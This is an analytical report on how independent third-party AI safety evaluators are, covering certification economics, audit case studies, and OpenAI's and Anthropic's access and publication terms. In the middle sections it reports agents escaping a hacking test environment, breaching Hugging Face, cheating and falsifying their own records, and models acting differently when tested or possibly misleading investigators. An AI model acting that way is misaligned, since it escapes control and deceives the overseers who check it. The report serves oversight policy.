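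Developers could fairly easily announce each evaluation before it begins, naming the evaluator and giving a date for the report. Readers could then hold a missing report against the developer. A duty to publish every result would go further, but a firm that must reveal whatever it learns may choose to learn less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects for this reason.

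Published criticism also makes an evaluator's favourable reports more valuable. For example, METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's report showed that METR can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion about a partner, though readers still don't know how often it would do so.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

The discussion so far has assumed that an evaluator gives the right answer with some probability. Evaluators also have interests, and economists have asked what a certifier would choose to reveal if firms were its customers.

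Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and each firm knows the value of its own product but cannot prove it. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they pay the average, 50. A certifier now sells a certificate that every product qualifies for. Once buyers expect all firms to have one, they assume a firm without it is selling something worthless, so each firm will pay almost 50 for a certificate. The certifier ends up with nearly all the money, and buyers still can't tell which products are better.

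Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets, the best strategy for a certifier without competitors is to reveal only whether quality passes some minimal standard. The certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

AI evaluators don't sell certificates for profit in this way, and some of them decline developers' money. But an evaluator might want access to unreleased models as much as a certifier wants fees. If everyone came to expect an outside evaluator's name in a system card, a developer would need one to avoid looking bad, and might not care much whether the evaluation was good. An evaluator could then trade its name for access. Lizzeri's model shows only that a certificate can be in demand without being informative, not that this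 happens in AI.

The firms in Lizzeri's model already know how good their products are, whereas AI developers are often unsure whether their own models are safe. Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who learn their quality only from the certifier's test. They find that a profit-maximising certifier offers a precise test at a price that only some sellers accept. Sellers who get bad results can then withhold them, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who were never tested. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers take, because buyers would then have more reason to suspect a seller that reports no result.

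Credit rating agencies use about 20 grades, but only around half of American municipal bonds have a rating, while the much cruder Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. This tradeoff between detail and coverage depends on the certifier's fees, so it applies only loosely to AI. Still, it suggests the public might learn more from a basic check on every developer than from a thorough review of just two that agree to it.

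Competition and reputation, the usual remedies for a certifier's bad incentives, are not fully reliable. Dranove and Jin note that competition can also encourage firms to shop for a lenient certifier, especially when outsiders can't see which certifiers a firm has approached. A certifier has reason to protect a good reputation, but it can build one and then exploit it, because people take a long time to distinguish dishonest ratings from honest mistakes. A reputation for leniency can even attract customers, as it does for American garages that test car emissions, which get more business if drivers believe they pass cars easily.

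Disclosing conflicts of interest can also backfire. According to research that Dranove and Jin cite, people who learn that an adviser is biased don't discount the advice enough, and the adviser may feel free to exaggerate more.

Economists disagree about whether it is always better to charge the buyer instead of the seller. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that a market can be more transparent when sellers pay for certification, because buyers can then take a missing certificate as a bad sign. If buyers order the tests privately, a seller without a certificate doesn't look suspicious.

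### What happened in other industries

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure the pollution from its chimneys and pipes.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers checked how honest auditors were under the ordinary system by sending independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat the auditors' measurements at some of the plants that still used it.

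The auditors reported that only 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, while the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' numbers. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors presumably never took them.

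About half of the plants went into a reformed system. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. In the first year the fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, while plants outside the system said they paid about 24,000. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

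False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

These figures allow a rough version of the Bayesian calculation with real data. In the ordinary system, the engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. If auditors never marked a clean reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of the real violations, and a favourable reading justified raising trust from 56% to only 66%. In the reformed system, by the same method, auditors passed about 14% of violations, and a favourable reading justified raising trust from about 62% to 92%. The invented tests earlier in this section, which passed 60% and 20% of unsafe models, are therefore fairly close to how real auditors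 have performed under bad and good incentives.

However, the bad audits in Gujarat lent the plants little credibility. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the ordinary audits were unreliable, and the regulator's staff hardly looked at them. A nearly worthless evaluation misleads no one if everyone knows how little it is worth. So even if critics showed that AI evaluations are weak, they would also need to show that people overrate them.

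Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. The researchers also think the changes supported one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency. This is a reason to be cautious about AI proposals that only separate the payer from the evaluator.

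More honest audits under the reformed system also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. Plants seem to have responded to accurate information because they expected the regulator to use it against them.

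Edelman's study of websites is closer to AI evaluation in one respect, because the system it covers was purely voluntary. In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular sites, using automated tests that gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to it, or installed the site's software and checked it for spyware.

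Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. Edelman argues that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and could get one easily, since TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It also concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

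TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding when an early version came out. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true and Edelman could still be right, because bad sites can improve a little and still be worse than average. A fairer objection is that Edelman measured things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. But visitors probably didn't know that and took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, just as someone might assume from a biology test that an AI model is safe in every way. The paper also discloses that Edelman sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the safety data.

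The seals seem to have kept their good reputation after their quality declined. By Edelman's later measurements, none of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites then exploited because visitors were slow to learn that it had become less reliable. AI evaluators could have the same problem if careful early partnerships create a reputation that less careful developers can use later.

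A competing seal, BBBOnline, examined applicants more thoroughly and was more informative. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few members, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically reliable, but it doesn't show the same problem. BBBOnline also had a backlog of applications, attracted far fewer sites than its competitor, and eventually closed the programme to newcomers.

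Credit ratings offer a way to test whether it matters who pays the evaluator. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made this change. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but they rose after the switch and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the credit quality was lower.

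Higher ratings aren't always less accurate, though that pattern looks like bias. An agency with a contract may see private information from the issuer, and some of it will be favorable. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, since a partnership with a developer gives them both better evidence and a reason to keep the developer happy.

Charging investors can also bias ratings. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that ratings are likely to lean towards what the paying investors want to hear, which depends on the positions they hold. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator that depended on donations from people worried about catastrophe might similarly be tempted to overstate the risks, and expert readers would be a useful check on that too.

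### Where the comparison with AI fails

The auditors in Gujarat measured particulates against a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could repeat the measurements with the same equipment to check whether the first had reported them truthfully. Bond ratings can also be checked eventually, by whether the issuer repays the debt.

AI evaluators often have no fixed standard of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the risks of the most capable AI systems, because the technology changes so fast. Most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems. It is hard to define the intended use of a model that can attempt almost any task on a computer, and harder still to list all the ways people might misuse it.

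METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol left room for interpretation. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating, and no law sets a time horizon above which a model is too dangerous to release. The closest thing to a limit was the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a client had to invent a pollution reading, but an AI evaluator could do it by choosing the more reassuring of two defensible interpretations, perhaps without noticing.

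This also means nobody can fill in the Bayesian calculation for a real AI evaluator. Duflo and colleagues had an independent measurement, so they could estimate how many violations the auditors had missed. Nobody knows whether METR or UK AISI would miss 20% or 60% of catastrophically dangerous models. No catastrophe has followed a favourable report, but this is weak evidence that evaluators catch dangerous models, because a dangerous model might do no harm for a long time.

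Outsiders also know less about the terms of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually through individual contracts that the public never sees. Public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, so a reader who wanted to correct for suppression, as in the example above, wouldn't know how large a correction to make.

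So Gujarat's reforms would only partly work for AI. A government or an independent fund could assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common pool, which would reduce their incentive to be lenient. Paying evaluators for accuracy is much harder without a right answer to compare their reports with.

Some narrower questions have right answers that a second team can check, such as whether a safeguard blocks a particular kind of request, how many hacking challenges a model solves, or whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run. A favourable report on one of these can justify a good deal of trust on that question, but much less trust in the model as a whole.

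Governments or developers might also be able to test the evaluators. Dranove and Jin mention that many American motor vehicle departments secretly check the garages that inspect exhaust fumes. A government or developer could similarly train a known flaw into a model, give it to evaluators along with ordinary models, and record which evaluators find the flaw. Enough of these tests would show roughly how often each evaluator misses that kind of flaw, but not how often it misses dangers that nobody has thought to plant.

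## Who decides what evaluators may see, how long they have and what they may publish?

Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's abilities in biology. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days, or six days counting the weekend. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR took these figures from a disclosure SecureBio published.

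Other tests have been similarly short. SecureBio had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, for one week in April 2026. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI models can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, and the developer caps its use, so they run out of requests before finishing a large test.

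These caps matter because the most worrying behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator who can run the model 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of seeing sabotage. With 500 runs, the chance is 39%, so the evaluator would miss about 61% of such models, which is as bad as the weaker test in the previous section's calculations. A danger found in a four-day test is still real, but a clean result from such a short test justifies much less trust.

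Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because the testing is voluntary. Companies don't have to share their private models, so "you have to stay on their good side." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that evaluators can only decide which terms are too undignified to accept. Accepting a four-day test is often reasonable, because turning it down leaves the public with no test. But if every evaluator accepts, the developer has little reason to offer more.

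Even with more time, evaluators could be misled by a model that recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts. To counter this, Apollo Research (2026) wants "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine and alter a model's internal activity as well as read its answers.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also questions whether the days before a release are the right time to test. He argues that a clever model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, an evaluator who starts a week before release may be too late, even if the other terms are generous.

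### What AEF-1 requires

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model close to the one the public will use, and for versions without safety filters. If its access is too limited to judge some aspect of the model, it has to say so in its report. It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and gives developers no control over its research.

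The evaluator also has to choose its own methods and control the analysis and writing. It publishes enough detail about the tests, tools and settings for readers to interpret the results. It can withhold dangerous information and protected intellectual property, but tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and it puts no obligation on developers, so it could not get SecureBio the other 16 days. It did lead SecureBio to publish how little time it had, which lets readers judge how much to trust the results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

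### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public record of an evaluator's terms comes from an investigation, not a pre-release test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work.

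On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour, and the investigators found that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted method, which pushes agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's question was fair and the answer useful, but it was the question most likely to make the models look better.

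OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either, or ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them were also out of scope. Anyone wondering how much to worry about OpenAI's next model would especially want answers to these questions.

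The original plan allowed two days on site. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This set partly overlapped with the first. To check whether it was complete, they looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

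The investigators say they substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to rely on a smaller set of transcripts that the company selected. This is unusually direct evidence that the terms of an evaluator's access affect its findings.

The investigators still could not run HPIM, the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test what else it might do. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming.

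The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. But the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. When it reviewed a transcript, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists this reliance on unreliable agents among the investigation's main limitations.

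OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, including some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood said the comments led them to remove nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this worry influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

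Critics said no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI could remove material it didn't want published, and the investigators needed its goodwill to get access to the next incident. In the critics' view, the company got the good publicity of outside scrutiny without accepting much scrutiny. Some wanted something closer to the American system for plane crashes, in which a government board investigates without needing the airline's consent. Many critics still praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

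The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Their concern about being invited back also serves a public purpose, because a company that regretted letting them in might investigate its next incident alone. Their report was also unflattering to OpenAI. It described agents that took control of the company's internal software, worked together to cheat and developed ways to falsify their own records.

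Still, readers cannot tell how much the worry about invitations softened the text, because milder wording doesn't leave a visible gap as an omitted fact sometimes does. The investigators at least disclosed the pressure, so readers can allow for it. An evaluator that mainly wanted to protect OpenAI would probably not have mentioned it.

### The fight over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators better terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He wanted them to have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also said that they should have "editorial independence".

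Charnock and colleagues explain why embedding evaluators in a company might work better than testing from a distance. Embedded evaluators can use sensitive systems on the company's premises, where it can protect its secrets more easily. They can also follow up on surprises, ask staff what a document means, and study risks that depend on how a company uses its own models. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. METR tried embedding in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's agents.

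Charnock and colleagues also describe good terms for evaluators. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would need a specific reason to refuse any further request. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators could take serious concerns to its board.

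OpenAI published its own list of principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often agree to such delays, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But a delay needs a deadline, or the developer can use it to block publication.

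In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. One of the two sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

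Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

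Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot confirm exactly what each company asked for. But any strict control they asked for would have continued an existing practice. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and METR had already needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

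The companies' fear of exposing trade secrets is reasonable, and it makes a fair rule hard to write, because the details that show why a model is dangerous may also show how the company built it. To judge whether OpenAI's other models could behave like HPIM, a reader of the Hugging Face report might want to know how HPIM was trained, but OpenAI removed some of that information as intellectual property. A developer that promises to redact only confidential material therefore still has a lot of discretion.

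Evaluators had demanded their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September: independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Concerns about retaliation soon arose at OpenAI. In October, CNBC (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors.

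The two accounts could both be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality policy by talking to an evaluator. Without knowing what the employees shared, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. But the dismissals could damage evaluations whatever the company's motive, because employees often know where a safety case is weakest and are less likely to say so if they think they could be fired for it. Evaluators therefore need written rules on which employees they can talk to and what those employees can safely tell them.

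### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators should be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. As Reuters reported, it is developing three tiers of access:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
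- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but evaluators can challenge these in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

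These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some early evidence also suggests that METR can still publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic. On 5 November, METR released an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

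The first tier is much weaker. SecureBio is in this tier as a reviewer of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's own rules give developers no authority to hide unfavourable results, but Anthropic has to approve the review before SecureBio can publish it. Those rules and the approval requirement are compatible only if Anthropic withholds approval solely to protect sensitive information, and readers would have trouble checking that.

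Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. A trial period makes sense for a company that is about to share dangerous information with people it doesn't know well. But it also means that SecureBio's chance of getting better terms depends on the company whose work it is judging. METR and Redwood described similar pressure at OpenAI, but here it is built into the arrangement.

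### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has a contract with different terms.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to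 confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The nonprofit will see a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1.

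Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and it is hard to see as independent scrutiny.

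| Arrangement | Time | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | 6 days, after a plan for 2 | Seven agreed questions; no use of the main model | OpenAI can redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
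| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 4 months | Selected models and records; pre-approved employees | Redactions; employees' statements need confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | 6 weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Several researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. She said employees are valuable because they "help you find your blind spots." If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who remembered the October dismissals might well not make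 contact.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors will investigate and can give each assessor different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list.

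Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators to do valuable work, but he says the agreements fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention the earlier promise. Someone who had heard only Altman's promise and then read that embedded assessments had begun would overestimate what the assessors can see. That misunderstanding gives OpenAI reputational cover, although in this case the evaluators are working against it. Transluce, for example, said in its announcement that it did not have employee-level access.

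### Do the new terms allow real scrutiny?

Some restrictions, such as a short visit, a narrow question or a model that the evaluator can't run, make an evaluator more likely to miss a danger. Others stop it from reporting a danger it has found. Readers can allow for a short visit if they know about it, but they can do much less about a suppressed finding. Time and access therefore largely determine how useful an evaluation is. Whether it shields the developer from criticism depends largely on whether the evaluator may publish bad news and say what the developer refused or removed.

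METR's agreement with Anthropic passes this test, at least as written. Anthropic's first tier fails it because the company can suppress a report by withholding approval. Apollo's terms with OpenAI mostly pass. The rule about employees' statements could prevent Apollo from publishing a serious allegation, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Transluce's terms have a more serious gap concerning internal models. HPIM, the main model in the Hugging Face incident, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the board's committee but could not publish the result. The public would depend on the committee or the company to disclose it. Transluce can say that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which might alert a careful reader but would not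 reveal the problem.

None of these arrangements, as the companies and evaluators have described them, gives an evaluator the right to do another assessment after a harsh report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for its second. A contract that guaranteed several assessments in advance, whatever the first one found, would remove much of the pressure to soften the first report without exposing any of OpenAI's trade secrets.

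## How independent are evaluators in money and personal ties?

Even with generous access and full publication rights, an evaluator might go easy on a developer because it needs the developer's money or free use of its models. Its staff might also hope to work for the developer, or might share friends and beliefs with its employees. An evaluator can have some of these ties without having others. METR, for example, takes no money from developers, but it depends on them for every unreleased model it tests, and some of its staff are close to their employees.

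### Who pays the evaluators

METR gets most of its money from donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. A developer therefore cannot cut METR's funding in response to a report it dislikes.

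This rule covers companies and their employees, but not their investors. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Donors who own part of a developer gain when it prospers, but they may also give to METR because they worry about AI, in which case they would want its reports to be harsh when the evidence supports it.

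In a viral post in September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares once held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help pay for METR's work through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in a foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. METR's published list of donors doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

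Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, as clients do in established industries. The payment never depends on the results. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a developer do not help evaluate it. In January 2026, Apollo announced it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

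Charging fees lets an evaluator grow without having to please donors. However, only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator has reason to keep each customer happy. Apollo raised this danger in 2023, but its published rules don't limit how much of its income can come from one developer.

### Accenture's two jobs

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to embed evaluators, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

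The fee is probably a less serious conflict than the money Accenture makes by helping other businesses use Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $1 billion from Anthropic over five years would be only about 0.3% of its revenue. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture and Anthropic launched a joint business group for this work in December 2025, and that Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, they would be publishing bad news about a product that their colleagues recommend to clients.

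Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, so it depends less on Anthropic, but it has an interest in customers trusting both. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, handles the evaluation work, and strictly separating it from the consultants might reduce the potential conflict of interest. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not acknowledge or address this conflict.

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, AI researchers published the open letter that set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. One condition, which Accenture appears not to meet, was that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a different test, that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could pass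 this test because Anthropic accounts for so little of its revenue.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, drew criticism over an undisclosed payment. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch updated its paper that day to disclose OpenAI's support for the work.

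OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

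Epoch then publicly explained who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to be more open with contributors. It also prepared a separate set of 50 problems and withheld the solutions from OpenAI, to check whether a model did worse on these than on problems whose solutions the company had.

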